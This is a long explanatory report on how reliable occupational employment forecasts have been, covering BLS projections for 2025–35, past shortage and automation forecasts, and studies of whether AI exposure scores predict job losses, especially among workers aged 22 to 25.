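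Some caution is justified because forecasters can foresee only part of any change, so good forecasts vary less than the outcomes do. Analysts are too cautious when they have evidence of a trend, as with secretaries, and still project that it will stop. Heppner recommends that BLS give strong reasons before it departs from an established trend, publish a range for each projection, and concentrate on large occupations. Publishing a range would help students the most, because a single growth figure does not show how uncertain it is, and the technical warnings that come with it are easy to miss.

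### The projections for 2025–35

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its newest projections, for 2025–35, on August 27, 2026. It expects total employment to grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growth of 10.9 percent from 2015 to 2025. The table compares the new projections with the previous edition, using BLS's *Employment by major occupational group* for 2024–34 and the BLS release for 2025–35.

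| Occupational group | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +12.4% | +13.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +7.2% | +8.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | +5.3% | +6.8% |
| Business and financial | +5.2% | +5.5% |
| Legal | +2.7% | +2.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +2.8% | +1.5% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
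| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |

Computing had the largest downward revision in the table. Its projected growth is now lower than that of healthcare practitioners but still about twice the average. Within computing, BLS expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6 percent and the number of computer and information research scientists by 21.8 percent, because it thinks companies will need them to develop and use AI.

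The Bureau of Labor Statistics labels its projections relative to average growth. It describes the 10 percent growth it expects for software developers and testers as "much faster than average", which is true only because the average is so low. It gave the same label to the 25 percent growth it projected for 2021–31, according to a copy of its text on the career site Truity. A student who compared only the labels would have missed that projected growth had fallen by more than half.

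Projected growth for lawyers has also fallen, from 10 percent for 2021–31 (Truity's copy of the BLS text) to 5.2 percent for 2023–33 (Machovec and colleagues) and 4 percent for 2024–34 (BLS's *Lawyers*). Projected annual openings for lawyers fell from 48,700 for 2021–31 to 31,500 for 2024–34. BLS expects demand for legal work to continue, but it also expects price competition to make firms cut costs and some routine work to go to software or low-cost providers. For all legal occupations together, it now expects about 82,600 openings a year.

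BLS's projections for registered nurses have changed little. *Registered Nurses* projected 6 percent growth for 2023–33, and BLS projected 5 percent for 2024–34. For 2025–35, the pay-data site Wagedex, which republishes BLS figures, lists an average of 19,470 new jobs a year. That is about 6 percent over the decade if nursing employment in 2025 was close to its 2024 level of 3.4 million. Replacing nurses who leave the occupation accounts for 89 percent of the 180,800 annual openings. BLS expects the fastest growth of any occupation, 41.0 percent, among nurse practitioners, who need a master's degree and so take longer to train.

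BLS projects the largest loss, 752,100 jobs, in office and administrative work. In each of the three evaluations above, the benchmark's error for this group was larger than BLS's, so BLS foresaw part of the change but not most of it. If that pattern continues and AI speeds up the automation that was already reducing these jobs, the projected 4 percent decline is more likely to be too small than too large.

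Total growth is also uncertain, because it depends mainly on how many people will be available to work, and immigration affects that number quickly. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports have linked slower job growth to the recent drop in immigration. If immigration recovers, most occupations could grow faster than BLS expects without any change in their relative prospects.

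Projected openings are more useful when compared with the number of people in training. US law schools enrolled about 39,700 first-year students in 2024, more than the 31,500 openings BLS expected each year for lawyers. Some students will drop out or choose other work, but experienced lawyers will also compete for the openings. In nursing, the 180,800 projected annual openings are close to the 185,000 US-trained students who took the licensing exam for the first time in 2021. At the 2022 pass rate, about a fifth of those students would fail.

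BLS doesn't make this comparison. The Dutch forecasts that researchers showed to school pupils do, so they come closer to what students need to know. But they also depend on a second forecast, of how many other students will choose the same field.

BLS last updated its evaluation of the 2014–24 projections in April 2026. On the same schedule, the evaluation of the 2025–35 projections would come out in about 2037. By then, a student who started college in fall 2026 and graduated on time would have been working for almost seven years.

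## Past expert forecasts of shortages and automation

The forecasts that reach students through the news, in which an expert or agency warns that a profession will soon have far too few or far too many people, are usually bolder than official projections. Of five famous warnings made between 1980 and 2016, four had not come true by the dates they gave. The fifth, a 2013 estimate of how many jobs machines could take over, extends to about 2030, but it fit the 2010s poorly. The forecasters were better at predicting how many people would train than how much work there would be for them.

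### The missing scientists

In April 1987, policy analysts at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published a study of the "pipeline" that carries students into science and engineering. *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony from Congress's audit agency, puts the projected shortfall at 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010, though the figure that became famous was 675,000. *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) reports that the final year of the shortfall varied from paper to paper, between 2000 and 2010.

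Peter House, who led the analysis, started from a solid fact. The number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would drop through most of the 1990s. He assumed that the share earning science and engineering degrees, historically 4 to 5 percent, would stay the same. To represent demand, he used the number of graduates in 1984–86, which was a record. In simplified form:

shortfall = sum over all years t of [D − s × P(t)]

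P(t) is the college-age population, s is the share who earn these degrees, and D is the annual number of graduates in 1984–86. The formula has no term for employer demand. D was a record, so the formula counted any return to normal as a shortfall, even if employers could fill every job.

House knew the numbers were weak. He told an advisory panel in 1991 that this was why his staff had refused to break them down by field or estimate demand separately. By then Congress had cited the shortage in a 1990 education law as a reason to spend more, and House had written in a forthcoming book that the argument helped justify doubling the NSF's budget. The president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, worried that clever students would move into fields with projected shortages and cause dangerous swings.

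*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reported that expert witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 1992 said the shortage had never materialized and many fields had a surplus. House replied that he had described a hypothetical situation and had not meant to forecast supply and demand. The NSF had given Congress the names of nine reviewers of the study. When Wells's agency contacted them, it found that eight had given no formal comments and the ninth couldn't remember doing so.

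The forecast was reasonable about supply. First-year engineering enrollment fell by 13 percent between 1988 and 1994. But the end of the Cold War reduced military work, and a recession reduced hiring elsewhere, so employers didn't face a shortage of graduates.

Warnings of shortages continued. Teitelbaum (2007), a demographer at the Sloan Foundation, told Congress that no one with an open mind had found objective data showing a general shortage of scientists and engineers, though narrow or very new fields could have one. He pointed out that employers, universities and funding agencies all gain from a larger supply, while students have hardly anyone to lobby for them. In slides from the same month, he cited technology companies' complaints of shortages in the late 1990s. Congress tripled the number of temporary visas for skilled workers starting in 2001, the year the technology bust began.

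### The missing professors

In 1989 William Bowen, a former president of Princeton University, and Julie Ann Sosa published *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences*. They projected a large shortage of professors from 1997 to 2002, with about four candidates for every five positions (quoted in Bousquet, *The Rhetoric of “Job Market” and the Reality of the Academic Labor*). In the humanities and social sciences, there might be only seven candidates for every ten positions. The New York Times reported the forecast on its front page.

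Their method, as Ehrenberg (1991), in *Projections of Shortages*, describes it, was more careful than the NSF's. They used the ages of current professors to estimate how many would retire, die or leave. They then projected student numbers from population and enrollment trends, and converted students into professors:

posts to fill = professors who leave + change in (students ÷ students per professor)

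The answer is sensitive to the last term, the number of students per professor. Suppose colleges have 160,000 students and 10,000 professors, or 16 students per professor, and 1,500 professors leave over five years. If enrollment and the ratio stay the same, the colleges have 1,500 posts to fill. If they allow 17 students per professor instead, a 6 percent increase, they need only 9,412 professors and fill 912 posts, 39 percent fewer.

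Ehrenberg, who wrote before anyone could check the forecast, noted that colleges could also respond to a shortage by hiring teachers without doctorates. Fewer than two-thirds of full-time faculty at major doctorate-granting universities had doctorates, and only 12 percent did at two-year colleges. He also noted that Bowen and Sosa based their supply figures on what they called "avowedly rough judgments".

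The predicted faculty shortage did not occur. States cut university budgets in the early 1990s, and colleges filled much of their teaching with part-time and temporary staff, while new humanities PhDs kept competing for too few permanent posts. The NSF had also projected a shortage of science PhDs for the 1990s, but Zare writes in *Preparing Future Ph.D.'s For A Changing Job Market* that events turned out differently. According to the National Academies, physicists who couldn't find suitable work in physics took jobs in finance.

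This mistaken forecast was especially harmful because it predicted a shortage for the years when new doctoral students would graduate. Someone who read the news in 1989 and started a humanities doctorate the next year would have finished around 1998, in the middle of the predicted shortage. Universities also had little reason to discourage applicants. Teitelbaum cites research from the 1990s which found that departments admit doctoral students according to their own need for them and largely ignore the outside job market.

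### The surplus of doctors

By contrast, the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC), which the US government set up in 1976, reported in 1980 that the country was heading for too many physicians. An eighteen-year-old who started college that year could not have finished even the shortest residency, the hospital training after medical school, before 1991. The table uses figures from *Physician Manpower* (1981) by Jacoby, who had directed the office that staffed the committee.

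| Year | Expected supply | Estimated requirement | Surplus | Supply as a share of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 535,750 | 466,000 | 69,750 | 115% |
| 2000 | 642,950 | 498,250 | 144,700 | 129% |

The committee estimated the supply of physicians by following them through training and into retirement. To estimate how many would be required, panels of experts judged how many people would have each condition, how many of them should see a doctor, how often, and which visits a nurse or assistant could handle. The committee chose this method over extrapolating from how often people saw doctors, because extrapolation would have built the faults of the existing system into the target. The panels used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates as a group until they approach consensus. The internal medicine panel made these judgments for about 400 categories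 of disease.

GMENAC's supply forecast was very accurate. A straight line between its figures for 1990 and 2000 gives 557,000 physicians in 1992, and the actual number, counted GMENAC's way, was about 563,000. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) gives a higher total for 1992, 627,723 active physicians, because it counts each of about 99,000 doctors in training as a full physician, while GMENAC counted each as roughly a third. *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) found that the forecast for 2000 was also within 5 percent of the actual number.

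The estimate of requirements was much weaker, and there were signs of this at the time. Researchers compared how often surgeons operated in different parts of Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. The whole country would have needed about 18,000 surgeons in seven specialties in 1990 at the lowest local rates of surgery, and 38,000 at the highest. GMENAC's experts estimated 30,000. The committee treated any specialty with 80 to 120 percent of its required doctors as near balance. By that standard, the total supply it forecast for 1990 was near balance, although it announced a surplus.

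In the mid-1990s, members of the Institute of Medicine's committee still disagreed about whether to call the supply of physicians a surplus or only abundant. But in January 2005, another federal advisory council forecast a shortage of 85,000 to 96,000 physicians in 2020 and asked for 3,000 more medical school places, according to Forte (2006). In 2006, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) called for a 30 percent increase in medical school enrollment by 2015, according to its *Projections of Future Medical School Enrollment*.

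GMENAC estimated how much care people ought to need, but Americans bought more than that as they grew older and richer and medicine could do more for them. Doctors may also have created some of the demand. The Institute of Medicine expected a surplus of doctors to raise total spending as long as many of them were paid for each service, which implies that extra doctors find extra work.

The long fear of a surplus probably affected students by limiting the number of medical school places. Medical schools had 16,501 first-year students in 1978–79 and 16,488 in 2002, although GMENAC had assumed that the number would grow to about 18,150 without its advice. HRSA, the federal health workforce agency, acknowledges that past projections influenced how many physicians the country trained. Meanwhile, hospitals filled their training posts with graduates of foreign medical schools, whose number in residencies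 and fellowships rose from 12,433 in 1988 to 22,706 in 1993. Holding down places therefore did little to limit the number of doctors, but it kept Americans out of a profession that turned out to have jobs for them. Green and colleagues advised family doctors to "avoid over-reacting to the workforce study of the day."

### Forty-seven percent of jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Handel describes their method in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*. They held a seminar with machine learning researchers, who labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm to predict those labels from nine skill ratings in a US government database, and applied it to about 700 occupations. The ratings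 covered the abilities they thought machines lacked. They classed an occupation as high risk if the algorithm gave it at least a 70 percent probability of being automatable.

The algorithm was good at predicting the researchers' opinions, but nobody had checked those opinions against jobs that machines had taken. Some results were odd, with roofers, models and animal breeders rated highly automatable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that the estimates implied the number of US groundskeepers would fall from a million to 50,000 in ten to twenty years, though no robots were doing the work at the time.

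Handel, a BLS economist giving his own views, examined how employment in the three risk groups changed over the next eight years. The BLS projections, which Frey and Osborne had used only for their starting figures, predicted these changes better than the risk scores did. Handel expects the high-risk group's share of all jobs to fall by only 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030. Three other studies changed some of Frey and Osborne's assumptions and estimated that about 10 percent of jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

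Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, but not when employers would use them. Their readers were less careful about timing, and the International Labour Organization (2015), for example, described 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries as at high risk of displacement within a decade or two.

Handel's test is a fair assessment of the 2010s, but his employment data stop at 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and the period Frey and Osborne had in mind runs to 2030 or later. Their ranking of occupations by risk has arguably proved less accurate than their estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. They rated low-paid, less educated workers as most at risk and most professionals as facing little risk, whereas most exposure scores for generative AI rise with pay. A student who used the 2013 ranking to find a safe career would have headed toward the kinds of work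 that AI now does best.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists. He based this forecast on his own judgment as a leading expert in the technology.

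A new US doctor who ignored him and began training in radiology in 2017 would have started work in about 2022 or 2023, in one of the best job markets the specialty has had. In 2025 US programs offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and filled nearly all of them. Average pay was around half a million dollars, well above what it was in 2015, and many hospitals had vacancies they couldn't fill.

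Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs. Software matches or beats radiologists at spotting some conditions, and hospitals use it widely. But most of these tools detect only one kind of finding in one kind of image. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, carry out procedures, and take legal responsibility for the report.

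If a radiologist spends 40 percent of the day reading scans and AI halves that time, each patient takes 20 percent less work. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 25 percent, and it has been rising for years as the population ages. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

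### Errors that could return in forecasts about AI

The NSF based its estimate of demand on a record year, and GMENAC based its estimate on expert opinion. The equivalent mistake about AI is to assume that the amount of legal work or programming is fixed, so that every hour AI saves removes an hour of employment. But assuming that cheaper software will always sell enough to keep programmers busy is also a guess, because forecasters seldom have an estimate of the price elasticity of demand.

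Forecasts of a glut in programming are also likely to ignore how the supply of workers adjusts. Undergraduate computing enrollment has fallen by about a fifth in two years, so a projection of job seekers in 2030 based on the large classes of 2024 will be too high. But new graduates are only one source of workers, as in engineering, medicine and nursing, and other sources can make up part of the difference.

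Radiology is the standard example of why automating a task need not remove a job, but people now take a little too much comfort from it. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI couldn't do their remaining tasks and the law required a doctor. Both conditions could change, and many occupations never had the legal protection. The example is least useful for judging the prospects of beginners in fields such as law, where AI could take over much of a junior post while the occupation as a whole survives.

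Dates may be the hardest part of a forecast to get right, because employers adopt a technology only after it works, becomes cheap enough and fits their rules. Handel says BLS separates those stages for this reason. How much a wrong date matters depends on what the student is deciding. Hinton's five-year forecast was a very poor guide to the job market of 2022, but radiologists who started that year may work until the 2050s. If he was right about the direction of change, his warning could still matter for the second half of their careers.

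### What a run of false alarms is worth

Handel lists the fears of mass technological unemployment that followed the Great Depression, the arrival of mainframe computers and the spread of personal computers. An economic boom ended each of these fears, and he thinks people repeatedly mistook a weak economy for a permanent effect of technology. That is a good reason to be careful about attributing the weak market for new programmers to AI, since it began when interest rates rose and technology companies cut staff.

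But some of the forecasts in his list were wrong only about the timing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1990, chess players could have correctly pointed to three decades of failed predictions, yet a computer beat the world champion seven years later.

Experts have also underestimated change. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules that would replicate a driver's behavior. A year later, five driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course, because their builders had used machine learning instead of writing down all the rules. Handel found that BLS's cautious projections underestimated the change in the occupational mix between 1978 and 1990, when work was changing fast, by 4.6 percentage points.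 A method that assumes gradual change can therefore have a good record and still do poorly when change speeds up.

False alarms can make the next alarm more or less likely to be right, depending on what produced them. Suppose a big change is certain to come in one of the next ten decades, each equally likely, and someone predicts at the start of every decade that it will come in that decade. The first alarm has a 10 percent chance of being right. After seven false alarms, only three decades are left, so the eighth has a 33 percent chance. Suppose instead that every alarm has the same unknown chance of being right, and that all values of that chance seem equally likely at the outset. After k false alarms, the chance that the next one is right is 1/(k + 2), which falls from 50 percent at the start to 11 percent after seven.

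Warnings of a scientist shortage look more like the second case. The same interested groups repeated them, and nothing built up between warnings that made a shortage more likely. Warnings about automation resemble both cases. Many came from people who misread a recession or had something to sell, but machines kept improving after each alarm and have since gained abilities that Frey and Osborne's panel counted as barriers to automation in 2013. Unlike in the first case, nothing guarantees that the change will come within a set number of decades, so the number of past alarms can't settle whether it will. A student would learn more from what AI can do now in a particular occupation, and from whether employers there have started to hire fewer beginners.

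## AI exposure scores and whether they predict employment

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Economists built the scores for research, but students now see them in news stories, in career tools and, since August 2026, on the BLS website. So far the scores have been poor predictors of which occupations would shrink. They have been better predictors of which occupations would employ fewer young people, although economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

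### From a task list to a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 923 occupations and lists the tasks in each. Researchers rate the tasks, or the abilities behind them, and average the ratings for each occupation.

Felten, Raj and Seamans published an AI exposure index in 2021, before chatbots were common. They picked ten AI applications, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and asked 2,000 people on an online work platform whether each could be used for 52 human abilities in O\*NET. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities that respondents linked to AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the index doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

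The most widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. A task counts as 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is then

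score = sum over all tasks i of w(i) × β(i)

where β(i) is the task's rating and w(i) is its weight, such as its share of working time.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, measured observed exposure instead. They matched O\*NET tasks to work-related conversations with Claude, the company's AI, and to requests that other software sends it. A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 uses or if GPT-4 rated it 0 in 2023. Otherwise its score is 0.5 plus half the share of uses in which Claude does the task largely on its own. The score is 0.5 if people use Claude only as a helper, and 1 if Claude does the task largely on its own in every use.

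Researchers at Microsoft matched conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to O\*NET work activities, which are broader than tasks. They also accounted for how often the AI succeeded and how much of each activity it covered.

The table scores an invented occupation with three tasks, and assumes that Claude does 60 percent of the letter-writing on its own.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Observed score |
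|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting standard letters | 40% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Searching the employer's private records | 30% | 0.5 | 0 (too few uses) |
| Meeting clients | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The occupation scores 0.55 by one method and 0.32 by the other, though the work is the same. The 0.5 credit for tasks that need extra software is also only a convention. Counting those tasks as 0 would lower the first score to 0.40, and counting them as 1 would raise it to 0.70. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) re-rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs with seven newer models and found that the credit given to these tasks determines whether its index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings.

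Observed scores have a different weakness, because they depend on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US jobs but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of jobs and 0.7 percent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut estimated the link between exposure and employment using scores from ten sets of usage data, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimate.

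### Four categories from BLS

With its 2025–35 projections, BLS published a table that sorts 831 occupations by AI exposure into low, moderate, high and very high. BLS combined the four scores described above with a fifth from Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate tasks using Eloundou and colleagues' rules.

BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median (here, the average) of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and observed ranks of 0.5 and 0.8 would get 0.7 and 0.65. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar medians into the four categories. BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some sources don't cover every occupation.

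Combining five sources protects against the oddities of any one score, but the sources overlap. Three depend on the approach of Eloundou and colleagues, because Eisfeldt's team copied it and Anthropic uses Eloundou's 2023 ratings as a filter. An error in that approach could affect both the theoretical and the observed rank.

Ranks also don't show the overall level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, each occupation would keep its rank and its category.

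BLS writes that an AI exposure category is "not a forecast of employment growth or decline." The category also doesn't predict pay, productivity, the replacement of workers or the chance that employers will adopt AI. BLS adds that a job with low exposure isn't necessarily safe, and that the categories don't distinguish automation from assistance. BLS published the categories to help people plan careers, but those people mostly want to know about jobs and pay.

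### Why a high score can mean more jobs or fewer

As with software developers in the BLS projections, the effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25 percent, so that each unit of output needs 1/1.25 = 0.8 times as much labor. If labor is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 0.8 of its old level, and customers buy 0.8^(−ε) times as much. The number of jobs then changes by the factor

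0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1−ε)

Employment falls by 11 percent at ε = 0.5 and rises by 12 percent at ε = 1.5, though the two occupations could have the same tasks and the same exposure score.

Assuming that labor is the only cost makes growth look more likely. If labor makes up half the price and other costs stay the same, the 20 percent saving on labor lowers the price by only 10 percent.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if labor is the whole price | Change in jobs if labor is half the price |
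|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |
| 2.5 | +40% | +4% |

When labor makes up half of a product's price, jobs grow only if the price elasticity of demand is above about 2.1. Anyone who argues that cheaper software or legal advice will create jobs therefore has to show that the savings will reach customers and that customers will then buy much more.

The size of the effect also depends on the tasks that AI can't do. In the radiology example, AI halves the time for tasks that take up 40 percent of the day, which raises output per worker by 25 percent. If AI did those tasks instantly, the gain would reach its maximum of 67 percent, because the remaining human tasks, called bottlenecks, would still take the same amount of time.

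Steele and Cruz describe the same limit with a standard production function:

Y = [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is technology input, H is human work, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With A = H = 10, output is 10. If A doubles, output rises to 13.3 when production needs both inputs (ρ = −1) and to 14.8 when they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8). If H stays at 10, output can never exceed 20 when ρ = −1, however much A grows. When ρ = 0.8, output has no upper limit, and a firm could keep expanding with the same staff or fewer.

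An average score also doesn't show how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) explains that when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, workers can shift their time to the others, which partly offsets the loss of work. An occupation with half its tasks fully exposed and half unexposed may therefore lose less work than one in which AI can do half of every task, although both have the same average score.

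Beginners and experienced workers often do different tasks, so AI can affect them differently even in the same occupation. Suppose junior and senior labor each make up half the cost of a service. AI cuts the junior hours in each unit by 40 percent and the senior hours by 10 percent, so the price falls by 25 percent. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy a third more. Demand for junior hours then falls by 20 percent (0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8), while demand for senior hours rises by 20 percent (0.9 × 1.33 = 1.2). Total spending on labor doesn't change, so a forecast for the occupation as a whole would miss the fall in demand for beginners.

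### Fewer jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known test of exposure scores found a gap by age like the one in this example. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for other firms, to follow the same group of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

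Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

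The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or be laid off. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, so a student who looked only at starting salaries would have seen little sign of the decline. The pay records exclude bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of use that hands tasks to AI. There was no such decline for use that assists the worker. This supports scoring the two kinds of use separately, but the usage data have the weakness that Yin and Ogut describe, because they cover only the tasks that Claude's users bring to it.

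AI exposure scores partly predicted early-career employment, which rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations and about 30 percent of the most exposed ones. A student who avoided every highly exposed occupation would have avoided many declining ones, but also some that were employing more young people.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They tested other explanations by adding controls that compare occupations alike in some other respect. The table shows the estimated change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in firms observed since 2018.

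| Controls | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the estimate with all three controls is not statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have hurt the market for young graduates. But AI is especially good at the knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. The two explanations can't easily be separated with these data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

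Timing is another objection. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a lower risk of claiming benefits, but their advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for the rate, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

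The control for interest rates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used might have missed this, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, when goods-producing industries reacted most. But interest rates rose sharply only once in these years, so many things that changed in 2022 would appear to follow them. The gap for young workers also kept widening after rates stopped rising. Benefit claims are a poor measure of reduced hiring, since a graduate who never found a first job usually can't claim.

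Part of the decline was a return to normal. By mid-2020, when many people could work from home, young workers in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They had lost that advantage by November 2022. Since then they have fallen about 17 points, to well below their position before the pandemic, and the end of a temporary boom can't explain that drop.

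Steele and Cruz cite research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. Remote work could have a lasting effect on this hiring because it makes beginners harder to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do remotely also tend to be jobs that AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data and still found a link to AI, so the result seems to depend on the data.

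The size of the gap depends even more on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing better than others. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, so some young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. The 19 percent figure probably overstates the national decline but may be about right for offices in finance and technology.

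Government payroll records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares combinations of industry and state, and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in interest rates may have caused up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which weakens the claim that AI was doing beginners' work, since few firms could have reorganized so quickly. Employers may have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

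Together, these studies indicate that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have probably worsened, and that AI is probably one of several reasons. How much of the decline is due to AI is unknown, and studies based on exposure scores may never determine this, because the occupations most exposed to AI also differ from other occupations in education, remote work and recent hiring.

### Tests on whole occupations

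Results for workers of all ages are much weaker. Gad Levanon, a labor economist, compared two exposure rankings with federal counts of jobs by occupation, including the 2025 counts released in May 2026. Levanon measured job growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations between 2023 and 2025, after removing the effect of growth or decline in the industries where people worked. If exposure predicted job losses, the correlation between exposure and job growth would be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for Felten and colleagues' index and +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' score.

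With 29 groups, chance alone could move these numbers a lot. A correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true value from about −0.32 to +0.41, so a modest link between Eloundou's score and job losses remains possible. The evidence against Felten's index is stronger, because its lower limit is about −0.10.

Clerical jobs fell the most. The number of customer service representatives grew 3.2 percent a year relative to their industries from 2015 to 2019, and shrank 4.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Operations managers, engineers and lawyers, whom Felten's index ranks as highly exposed, kept growing in number. Levanon argues that the jobs at risk are those that employers can reduce to a written procedure with easily checked results. A manager whose reports AI can write still has to make decisions and answer for them, but a records clerk may have little left to do once AI can keep the records.

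Levanon developed this explanation after seeing which jobs had fallen, so it needs to be tested on new data. Levanon has predicted that employment of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators will start to decline within two to three years. The last two occupations will provide a more informative test, because BLS had already projected a fall for claims adjusters.

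Other studies find little or no effect on the workforce as a whole. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) looked at several labor market outcomes using five exposure measures and got similar results with each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as evidence that exposed jobs have not seen widespread losses. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, although almost everyone used chatbots at workplaces that encouraged them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving young graduates' weak job market.

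*Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, helps reconcile these findings with the evidence on beginners. It found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, and that the fall came mainly from fewer people moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

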